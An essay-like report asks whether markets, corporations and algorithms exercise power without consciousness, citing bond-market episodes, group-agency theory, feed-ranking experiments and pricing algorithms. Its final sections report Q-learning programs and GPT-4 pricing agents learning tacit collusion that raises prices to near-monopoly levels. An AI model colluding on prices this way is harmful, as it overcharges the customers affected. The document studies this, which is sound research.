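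Much of the selling came from pension funds, many of which had in effect borrowed against their gilts. When gilts lost value, the lenders asked for more security. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands. Fund managers caught in this loop had to sell, whatever they thought of the tax cuts.

Kwarteng abandoned his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax on 3 October. Truss dismissed him on 14 October, the day the Bank's purchases ended, and restored a corporation tax rise he had cancelled. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, withdrew most of the remaining cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

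The market explains much of this. Without the jump in yields, a government with a large majority would probably have passed most of its budget. But Conservative members of parliament were already threatening to vote against the tax cut for top earners, and they, unlike bondholders, could end Truss's premiership. Her policy was also only part of the reason yields rose, since interest rates were rising in many countries and pension funds' borrowing magnified the fall in bond prices. Higher yields made the plan more expensive to finance, and politicians decided not to accept that expense.

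US President Donald Trump announced tariffs on almost all imports on 2 April 2025, with higher rates for dozens of countries from 9 April. The S&P 500 share index lost about 12% over the next four trading days. Frightened investors usually buy American government bonds, and at first they did, which pushed the ten-year yield down to around 4% on 4 April. Then they began selling, and by 9 April the yield had risen to about 4.5%. That afternoon Trump suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people had been getting "a little queasy".

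Trump's remark is unusually direct evidence that the market influenced him. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the pause had been the strategy all along, and falling share prices and worried businesses gave Trump other reasons to retreat. In the same announcement, Trump kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the rate on Chinese goods to 125%. The bond market therefore helps explain why he paused when he did, but not the remaining tariffs, which he did not withdraw even though yields were still near 4.5% at the end of the week.

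### Do impersonal forces coerce?

Hayek would have denied that anyone coerced the baker. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argues that one person coerces another by controlling their circumstances so that they have to serve the coercer's ends to avoid something worse. Because a market has no ends, it doesn't coerce anyone in this sense. Hayek accepts that, on this view, an employer does not coerce a man who takes a miserable job to keep his family from going hungry, even if no one else would hire him. But he makes an exception for the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who could demand almost anything in return for water.

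His view has an attractive side. The baker with nine competitors doesn't have to please any of them. Her workers can leave if she bullies them, and her customers don't need to care about her religion. If an official set every wage in town, people would have to win that official's favour. Milton Friedman, whom Mau quotes, likewise praised the market for coordinating millions of people "without coercion".

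Even if Hayek and Friedman are right about coercion, they have not shown that markets lack power over people. Competition still stops the baker from paying the wage she wants to pay. Hayek could reply that any economic order restricts people somehow, and that he prefers restrictions that serve nobody's will. That is a reason to prefer the market's power to an official's.

Mau rejects Hayek's view that prices carry information, and says that the market transmits "compulsory commands" instead. But a price can surely both inform and compel. The baker learns from the next shop's price of 1.00 that her customers can go elsewhere, and she loses money if she ignores it.

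Hayek's exception is also a problem for his argument, because it seems to cover lone employers too. The only employer in a poor district, like the owner of the only spring, may be able to shut off something people need to live. The impersonal pressure also depends on people who will use force. If the struggling baker stops paying for her flour, the miller can take her to court, and officials can eventually seize her oven. Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* that the usual contrast between voluntary markets and coercive politics is partly true but seriously exaggerated. The New York Review of Books summarised his view as being that there are no markets except under the protection of political authority.

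### The power of owners and traders

Another reply is that people in markets do face power, but all of it comes from other people. On this view, the bakers' wages are low because owners keep them low, and governments retreat because rich investors want them to.

Between 1858 and 1860, journeymen bakers in Ireland campaigned against night and Sunday work. According to a report that Marx quotes, they won day work in Wexford, Kilkenny, Clonmel and Waterford. In Cork, the masters defeated them by dismissing men. Bread from Cork presumably did not compete much with bread from Waterford, so competition alone seems unlikely to explain why one town got day work and the other didn't. The masters' determination probably mattered too, and a master who dismisses a man for attending a meeting has power over him in the ordinary sense.

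Lindblom later stressed that businesses also use their power deliberately. According to Social Science Works, he thought it naive to assume that the market steers companies entirely. Corporations have more money, knowledge and organisation than other interest groups, and governments listen to them because high unemployment can bring a government down. *The Despotism of Subsumption* (Mau, 2023) takes the opposite extreme, describing the capitalist's authority at work as "merely the form of appearance" of capital's impersonal power, which makes it hard to say what the masters in Cork did wrong.

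Owners' choices do not explain what happened in the potteries, however. A kinder owner in place of any one of the 26 would have faced the same competitors. All 26 had jointly said in public what they wanted, but they couldn't bring it about without Parliament. Marx wrote in his 1867 preface that he treated capitalists as "personifications of economic categories" and would not hold individuals responsible for conditions that had made them what they were.

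The gilt crisis is also evidence against the idea that markets simply carry out the wishes of the rich. Truss's government tried to cut taxes on companies and high earners. Many of the people whose selling helped to defeat her would have gained from the cuts, and the pension funds were not trying to defeat her. No single seller could have set the yield or saved her.

Some institutions did have that kind of control, and therefore had power on Lukes's account. The Bank of England lowered the yield within hours by offering to buy bonds, and Parliament could regulate the potteries. Even someone who denies that markets can act should accept that the baker's options shrank, and that no owner or customer could decide whether that happened.

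### Markets made of conscious people

All the buyers and sellers discussed so far are human, so the bakery example does not refute the objection that a market's power comes from the minds of the people in it.

In an experiment, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs, which did not seek profit, remember or learn. The programs traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Each program picked its bids or offers at random. In one version, a budget constraint kept buyers from bidding more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost.

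Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders actually achieve. Suppose three customers value a loaf at 1.40, 1.20 and 0.90, and three bakers can each make one for 0.80, 1.00 and 1.30. The total gain is largest when the first two customers buy from the first two bakers. Those customers value the loaves at 2.60 in total, and the loaves cost 1.80 to make, so the gain is 0.80. If the third customer buys from the first baker instead, that trade gains only 0.10. The first customer can still buy from the second baker, for a gain of 0.40, but the second customer values a loaf at less than it costs the third baker to make. The total gain is then 0.50, and efficiency is about 63%.

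With the budget constraint, the random programs reached nearly 100% efficiency. The small example suggests why. The third customer and the cheapest baker can agree only on a price between 0.80 and 0.90, and random bids seldom fall there. The keener customers can bid across a much wider range, so they usually get the bread first. In a follow-up, *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) argued that a market's rules produce high efficiency as long as traders follow them.

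The same reasoning applies to the ten bakeries. Suppose programs ran them and set prices at random, but never below cost. The bakery with the higher wages could not charge less than 1.02, so it would lose every sale that the others made below that price, even though no program had a view about wages or anything else. Many real sellers already use software to set prices, and most of it is more sophisticated than these programs.

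Later work showed that the programs did less than the first results suggested. In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that random traders settle near the price predicted by economic theory only when the supply and demand curves have a suitable shape. Traders that could learn a little did better across a wider range of markets. So mindless traders may distribute goods efficiently and still fail to reach a stable price, which is the part of the process Hayek cared about most.

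Other economists object to the budget constraint, which stopped the programs from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder called it the discipline of the market, but a shop doesn't stop a customer from paying more for a loaf than it is worth to her. She avoids that because she looks after her own interests. These critics argue that the constraint therefore gave some rationality to programs that supposedly had none. Their objection weakens the claim that traders need no rationality at all. It gives much less reason to think that traders need experiences, because a single line of code can impose the constraint.

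Human minds still do several things that the experiment's random bidders did not. Gode and Sunder set the value of the goods for each buyer, whereas the value of a loaf in a bakery comes from people who are hungry or like bread. Their market had no employees who could strike and no government that could change the rules. It also had no people whose options it could restrict, so it demonstrated efficiency, not power. Random bidders did well in a double auction, but bakeries post a price and wait for customers, so the result does not establish that random prices would serve a town equally well.

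## Are corporations agents without consciousness?

Unlike a market, a bakery company can have an opinion about what a loaf should cost, even one that most of its directors reject.

Suppose Ali, Brown and Cole, the directors of a bakery chain, are deciding whether to open a shop in the next town. They agree that they should open it if and only if there is enough demand and the company can afford the lease.

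| | Is there enough demand? | Can the company afford the lease? | Should it open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown | yes | no | no |
| Cole | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board decides every question by majority vote, it will conclude that the shop meets both conditions for opening but shouldn't open. The board's views are then inconsistent even though each director's are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

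The board can escape it by voting only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. The company then opens the shop, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. With a third condition, such as having a good local manager, the company can open a shop that all three directors oppose. This happens when each director doubts a different condition, because every condition then passes by two votes to one.

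The directors can instead vote only on the shop itself and turn it down. That is also consistent, but it leaves the board with no agreed reasons to apply to the next proposal. Boards also often face such questions months apart. If this board accepted the demand forecast in January and the cost of the lease in March, in June it must either overrule the majority who oppose the shop or take back a judgment that most directors still share.

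List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for any consistent views the members might hold, give each member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, by looking only at the votes on that question.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a group that reasons consistently can be an agent in its own right. To stay consistent, it must sometimes take a position that its members' votes on that question would not support. A landlord who wants to predict what a bakery company will do therefore can't just ask its directors what they think of his shop, but needs to know what the company has already committed itself to. List and Pettit don't think this requires a group soul. The company's views depend entirely on its members and how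 they are organised, but need not match the members' views on each question.

The method also depends on honest voting. Brown could stop the shop by voting "no" on demand, even though she thinks there is plenty, because Cole would also vote "no". If directors did this routinely, the company's recorded "beliefs" about demand would reflect only their disagreement over the shop, and there would be less reason to treat the company as an agent.

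### From votes to actions

An agent has to act on its views as well as hold them. Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations can do this because they have what he called an internal decision structure. Fourie describes this as an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions, which together turn individuals' actions and intentions into a decision of the company. If the bakery's rules authorise a regional manager to sign leases, her signature commits the company when she signs a lease, but not when she signs a personal card.

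The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers went further and classed corporations as artificial intelligent agents in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He used a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which requires only that something perceive its environment and act on it. Corporations do both, and they also make plans and use their resources to carry them out. Some of their knowledge is in databases and memos, but he thinks most of it is in the minds and skills of their members, including their knowledge of how people in that company do things. He considers it unlikely that a corporation is conscious in any meaningful sense.

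Kuipers argues that a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's removal of its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. This could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. One could object that other people at Apple pushed him out. Kuipers accepts that senior managers had a political fight, but he thinks the fight was also how the company made its decision, much as competition between groups of neurons can settle what a brain does.

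He is less convincing when he claims that a company's checks and balances largely prevent a founder or chief executive from changing its priorities. Jobs came back to Apple in 1997 and soon cut most of its products and reorganised the company around the few that remained.

### Is corporate agency a manner of speaking?

Individualists think that only people act. According to Fourie, a philosopher named Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Velasquez, who thinks companies have only "as if" intentions, likewise holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members.

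The bakery example is a problem for the simplest version of this view. "The company thinks it should open the shop" can't be shorthand for "most of the directors think so", because most of them don't. But an individualist can offer a longer translation that mentions only people and their agreements: each condition had majority support among the directors, and they had all agreed to act on the result.

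List has a different argument for taking group agents literally. Economists' theories treat firms as agents, and he thinks we should provisionally accept that the things in our best scientific theories exist. But scientists also use convenient fictions. An astronomer may treat a planet as a single point when calculating its orbit, even though the planet has a size. A defender of List has to show that economists would lose something important if they described only the people in a firm. That is plausible for a company with 100,000 employees but much less so for one with three directors.

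Ordinary speakers seem to side with List. *The Group Knobe Effect*, which reports several experiments, concludes that people tend not to think of a group's intentions as intentions that each member has. Although this doesn't show that the speakers are right, it makes it harder to claim that everybody already uses talk of a group's intentions as shorthand.

The individualist also has to explain the shop that all three directors oppose. She can say that they intended to follow their procedure and that the shop was an unwelcome result. But if the shop drives a family bakery out of business, the directors have affected that family's life in a way none of them wanted. If she attributes this power to the directors, she has to accept that people can exercise power without intending its effects.

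### Conditions for choice

Power in Gilabert's sense involves determining outcomes voluntarily, so a company can have it only if it can make choices. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets out three conditions for free will in a practical sense. The agent must pursue goals based on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action available, and those states must make the difference to what it does.

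The last condition, which he calls causal control, is the least obvious. Suppose a supermarket has a policy of matching its rivals' prices, and a branch manager cuts the price of a loaf after the shop across the road does. She would have left the price alone without the policy, but a different manager following it would also have cut the price. In List's sense, then, the policy makes the difference rather than the identity of the manager.

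List thinks that suitably organised companies arguably meet all three conditions and that AI systems could too. His test, much like the one in *Agents and Devices*, is whether treating a system as something that chooses explains it better than describing its mechanism does. He thinks thermostats and simple chess computers fail this test, and he doesn't claim that any present AI system passes it.

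A company may also seem to be a puppet of outside forces. The baker in the last section could not afford a rise of 0.05 a loaf for her workers, however much she wanted to pay it. List would probably say she still had a choice. He discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly told his accusers that he could do no other, and argues that Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to abandon his values. Similarly, the baker could have paid the rise and gone out of business. That may be enough for free will, but it gives her very little power over wages. A company with large profits and few rivals has much more power over them.

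None of the three conditions mentions experience. List says consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, since one being could conceivably choose and act without feeling anything, and another could have experiences while controlling nothing. He admits that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness, and he deliberately uses definitions without that requirement. Velasquez would therefore reject the first condition as List understands it. List has described a coherent kind of choice that doesn't involve experience, but he hasn't shown that everyone must accept it as real choice.

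### Could a company have experiences?

Materialists think a brain is conscious because of its physical parts and what they do together. Schwitzgebel asks why neurons can produce experience in this way if people cannot. The United States takes in information, monitors itself and has long responded to its surroundings in sophisticated ways. It is strange to imagine a country having experiences, but it is also hard to imagine how a mass of cells could, and we know that some do.

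Several theories of consciousness allow for conscious groups. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a central exchange that collects information from specialised processes and makes it available to all of them. A company could have something similar, such as a daily meeting where every department reports and receives instructions. List replies that the theory explains how information becomes available but not why anybody experiences it.

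List prefers integrated information theory because it applies to any physical system. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), which measures how strongly its parts depend on one another. In the simplified version he uses, one divides the system into two parts, fixes the present state of the first, and varies the state of the second at random. The less predictable the first part's next state becomes, the more that part depends on the second. One measures this dependence in both directions and finds the division where it is weakest, adjusting for the size of the parts. Φ is the total dependence across that division.

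For example, suppose two switches each copy the other's position every second. If the second switch's position is random, the first one's next position is a coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in reverse, so Φ is 2. If there are two such pairs with no connection between them, each pair still has a Φ of 2, but Φ for all four switches together is 0 because separating the pairs breaks no connection.

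List thinks a company is similar enough to the four switches to have a low Φ, though it is less disconnected than they are. Its departments depend more on their own staff than on one another. If some of the directors began to act at random, the rest would still behave in a fairly orderly way. Most of the complicated processing happens inside individual heads, and the messages between them add comparatively little. He expects a company to have a lower Φ than a mouse's brain. Under the theory, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Schwitzgebel rejects this rule, but if it holds and each employee's brain has a higher Φ than the company, the company isn't conscious.

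List estimates Φ informally rather than calculating it, which would require knowing exactly how all of an organisation's parts affect one another. The theory is also controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that would only do mechanical number-crunching but have a very high Φ. List answers that he needs Φ only as a necessary condition for consciousness, so such a system could have a high Φ without being conscious. But if Φ is not a necessary condition either, his argument fails.

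Even his collaborator Pettit seems to disagree with him somewhat. In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel discusses an article in which Pettit endorses a mild form of group consciousness that he hopes isn't too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel found it unclear whether Pettit meant that groups have experiences. *What it might be like to be a group agent* adds that if groups were conscious, their experience would probably be very different from that of their members.

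So corporations probably have no experiences, but this is much less certain than it is for a brick. If Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, some corporations may also be conscious, and those would not be examples of power without consciousness.

### Which mental states do people ascribe to companies?

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published experiments on how people talk about companies' minds. Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* describes the main one. Participants read ten sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corp., and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed states such as believing that profits would rise or intending to release a product, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five ascribed experiences such as great joy or excruciating pain,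 and their average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 4.7.

In another experiment, participants rated "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" 6.1 on average, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" only 2.8. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" got 5.3, and "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" got 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people accept that a company can regret something or be upset, but not that it can feel anything.

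But these pairs differ by more than the word "feeling". In each pair, only the more natural sentence says what Acme regrets or is upset about. Sytsma and Machery compared "Microsoft is depressed" with "Microsoft is feeling depressed", which differ only by that word, and found no significant difference.

Sytsma and Machery also repeated the main experiment with 51 students. The sentences about experiences again averaged low, from 1.6 to 4.0, while the others averaged 5.6 to 6.5. But they doubted the explanation, since people may find it odd to say that Acme feels joy simply because a company can't smile or laugh. When 22 other students rated sentences about behaviour, "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. The students knew that companies and people do different things, and that alone could explain the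 low ratings for joy and pain.

Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this worry with an example. Suppose a department at Microsoft notices that cash is running low and warns the others, which then stop their projects and think about their mistakes. That resembles depression in its causes and effects. Sytsma and Machery reply that participants who read about Acme are unlikely to imagine anything so specific.

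In another study, Knobe and Prinz asked whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. So people don't seem to think feelings require a humanlike body, and they may object to attributing experiences to something made up of other agents. But the chair also complained when others didn't carry out its requests properly, so it behaved much more like a person than Acme did.

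Culture and language further complicate the results. List cites a 2010 study by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggesting that the intuition that groups lack experiences is partly specific to certain cultures. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter reports that 70.2% of participants in another study said a wounded soldier who feels no pain during a battle still has pain. If many people think someone can have a pain without feeling it, researchers can't assume that participants use words like "pain" the way philosophers do.

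These experiments therefore don't establish why people deny that companies have feelings, and they couldn't settle whether companies have them. They show that people readily say a company intends something but are reluctant to say it is in pain. Velasquez may still be right that only conscious minds have real intentions, but people don't seem to need that assumption when they talk about firms.

### Do companies borrow their power from managers?

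Perhaps a company's power is really the power of the conscious people who run it. If so, its conduct should change when those people leave.

In September 2016 American authorities fined the bank Wells Fargo $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Over about five years, the bank had fired around 5,300 people for such misconduct. But it kept the sales targets that pressured its branch staff, and the misconduct continued. It did not announce that it would drop the targets until after the fine.

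But most of those 5,300 people were junior. John Stumpf, chief executive throughout those years, could have ended the targets sooner. On Lukes's account, Stumpf had a good deal of the power.

Senior people also changed in the American tobacco industry. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for about half a century. No chief executive stayed that long. Each inherited a profitable product and past denials that would presumably have been expensive to contradict in court. Any of them could have told the truth, so each had some power over what the public knew. But replacing one with another changed little, while a different policy would have changed a great deal, so by List's test the policy made the difference.

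An executive who leaves also can't take much of this power along. After Jobs left Apple in 1985, he still had his money and talent, but he could no longer tell Apple's engineers what to build, because his authority over them had come from his position in the company. In this respect, managers depend on the company for power at least as much as it depends on them.

A company still depends on people's minds to carry out its policies, but that doesn't make its power theirs. A general also needs soldiers who understand and obey orders, and few people would say that the army's power belongs to the soldiers and not to the general. The comparison is limited because the general is conscious and the company probably isn't. A critic can still insist that there must be consciousness somewhere in the chain, and every company in this section has employed conscious people.

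Kuipers suggests that a corporation, perhaps in finance, might eventually operate with no human workers or even shareholders. Such a firm could go on lending money, refusing loans and seizing property under rules its founders wrote before they died. Its borrowers and the judges who enforced its contracts would be conscious, but it would have no managers or owners whose minds could be the source of its power.

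## What control do ranking and pricing algorithms have?

Kuipers's lender with no human staff is still hypothetical, but companies already use programs to make many decisions that employees once made. On X and Facebook, a program determines which posts a user sees first, and at some petrol stations, a program sets the price of fuel. There are far too many of these decisions for employees to approve each one.

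### How a program ranks posts

A typical recommender algorithm starts by gathering perhaps a thousand recent candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from other accounts that similar users like. A trained model then predicts how the user would respond to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

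The program multiplies the probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. The company chooses the weights used to calculate the scores, and changing them can reverse the order of two posts. In this invented example, a like always counts as 1.

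| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 2 | Score if a reply counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a loaf | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Insult to a politician | 5% | 6% | 0.17 | 0.65 |

The loaf ranks first when a reply counts as 2, but raising that weight to 10 puts the insult first. The order changes once a reply is worth more than three likes. An engineer might raise the weight because she hopes people will talk to each other more. She doesn't need any view about politicians, and nothing in the program represents one.

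The company then retrains the model on what users did with the posts they saw. If a thousand people see the insult and 60 reply, the next version will predict replies to similar posts more confidently. The photo is now far down the page and produces little new data, so if the model underestimated how much people would like it, the mistake may last. Users also notice which posts get replies and may write more like them. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can therefore eventually change even a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. The algorithm influences both what those accounts post and which accounts the user follows.

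### Three experiments on Twitter and X

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers measured differences between the two sets in standard deviations, which describe how much ratings ordinarily vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). After reading them, users felt slightly worse about that side (by 0.17).

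The algorithm seems to have only partly given users what they wanted. They liked its selection slightly better overall than the chronological one (0.06), but liked its political tweets less (0.18). Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from users' opponents and attacks on the users' own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Giving users more control would therefore not necessarily have made their feeds more balanced.

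Because users rated each tweet immediately after reading it, these results could reflect reactions that faded within minutes. To look for longer effects, researchers have to change the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this without X's help in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They asked 1,256 American users to install a browser extension that could reorder posts. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added extra flagged posts to other users' feeds. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

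Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. According to Piccardi and colleagues, American partisans' feelings toward each other had taken about three years to change by that much. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer flagged posts. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling were no longer detectable after the experiment.

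About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Most of these people could not have said what had influenced them, unlike a person who gives in to a threat.

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed themselves. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the ranking X used in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study, about a quarter of whom had previously been using the chronological feed.

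Among those users of the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm later said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. The switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change detectably.

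Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who tried it were more likely to start following conservative activists. Those who did would still see the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had all chosen it over the default, so their personalities may have made them react differently from other users. The change also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the algorithm increased the conservative share of their political posts too.

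### Why Meta's experiments found no change in attitudes

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram seem to contradict these results. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

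Of two related experiments on Facebook feeds, one removed reshared posts and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on political attitudes.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner, whom the project had asked to evaluate it, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

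The direction of the switch is probably a better explanation. Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithm that many had used for years, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they turned the algorithm off. If an algorithm has already influenced whom people follow and what they believe, turning it off for three months may not undo that influence.

The experiments also made different changes to the feed. A chronological feed gave Facebook users less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and these effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, which may be why they found a change in feelings toward the other party when neither Guess's group nor Gauthier's did. Asking people about those feelings the day after the experiment ended may also have helped.

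Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed at the start of November 2020, while the studies were under way, to push down untrustworthy sources. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose criticism Courthouse News reported, estimated that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. This matters most for their finding about untrustworthy sources. The changes could explain why users' attitudes stayed the same only if Facebook's normal algorithm would have altered those attitudes.

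In all of these experiments, ranking had a large effect on what people saw. Its effect on what they thought was smaller and depended on the content, the platform and the people. But a company with a very large audience may not need to influence any one person much. Suppose ten million voters divide evenly between two parties, and a feed persuades one in a thousand supporters of the first party to switch. The second party then wins by 10,000 votes. None of these experiments showed that a feed had decided an election, but most of them could not have detected a shift that small.

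### Petrol stations that learn

Pricing programs affect people's options more directly, because a customer has to pay the price whatever she believes. The two Amazon booksellers' programs described earlier followed simple rules that raised the price of a book so absurdly high that it couldn't last. Programs that learn from profits can settle on high prices that benefit sellers at customers' expense.

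Suppose two petrol stations on the same road can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 600 a day if both charge the high price, and 400 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 800, while the other earns 200. A station therefore earns more that day by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so one would expect both to charge it.

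But the stations compete again the next day. If one cuts its price and the other responds with two days of low prices, the first earns 800, then 400, then 400, for a total of 1,600 instead of the 1,800 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Once each station expects this response, both can keep the high price without discussing it.

Q-learning, an older technique from artificial intelligence, allows a program to find such a pattern by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation, such as "both prices were high yesterday". After each day it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

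new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (today's profit + *d* × best estimate for tomorrow's situation)

Here *a* is a small number that determines how fast the program learns, and *d* is slightly below 1, so later profits count a little less. If a price cut earns 800 today but usually leads to several days of low profit, the estimate for cutting gradually falls below the estimate for leaving the price alone. The formula has no term for a rival or for an agreement with one.

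In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. After a price cut, they punished each other with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

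Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. Q-learning programs need long, expensive training, and a competitor who understands them can easily exploit them. A high price could also come from poor learning. If a program never discovers that a price cut would raise profits, it keeps its price high even though competitors wouldn't punish a cut. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that results depend heavily on how the algorithm works and what it knows about demand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs Asker's group studied tried new prices mechanically, and that programs which experiment at random do learn genuine collusion.

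The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in a 2024 paper. Stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

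If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have gained from it too. Weaker competition explains the pattern better. But the economists had to guess which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked. It may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may just have matched rivals' prices very quickly. Fast matching could also discourage cuts, because a station gains little from a low price that its neighbour copies within minutes.

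### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the main practical objections to Q-learning because they are already trained and can handle many kinds of market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next round. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not instruct it to avoid price cuts or tell it that its competitor was a program.

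The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared two slightly different versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the other encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to much higher ones and brought total profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

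The agents' written plans sometimes mentioned price wars, almost always as something to avoid. To test whether these remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning, for example, against drastic price cuts. On average, this raised the agent's next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by a similar amount. The test was imperfect because the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but they did so in both cases and the prices moved in opposite directions.

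In the experiment, the words in the agents' plans explain their prices, and the results would be the same whether or not any feeling accompanied those words. Human managers also avoid price wars, and some of them presumably worry about them, so it is natural to describe the agents as afraid of one.

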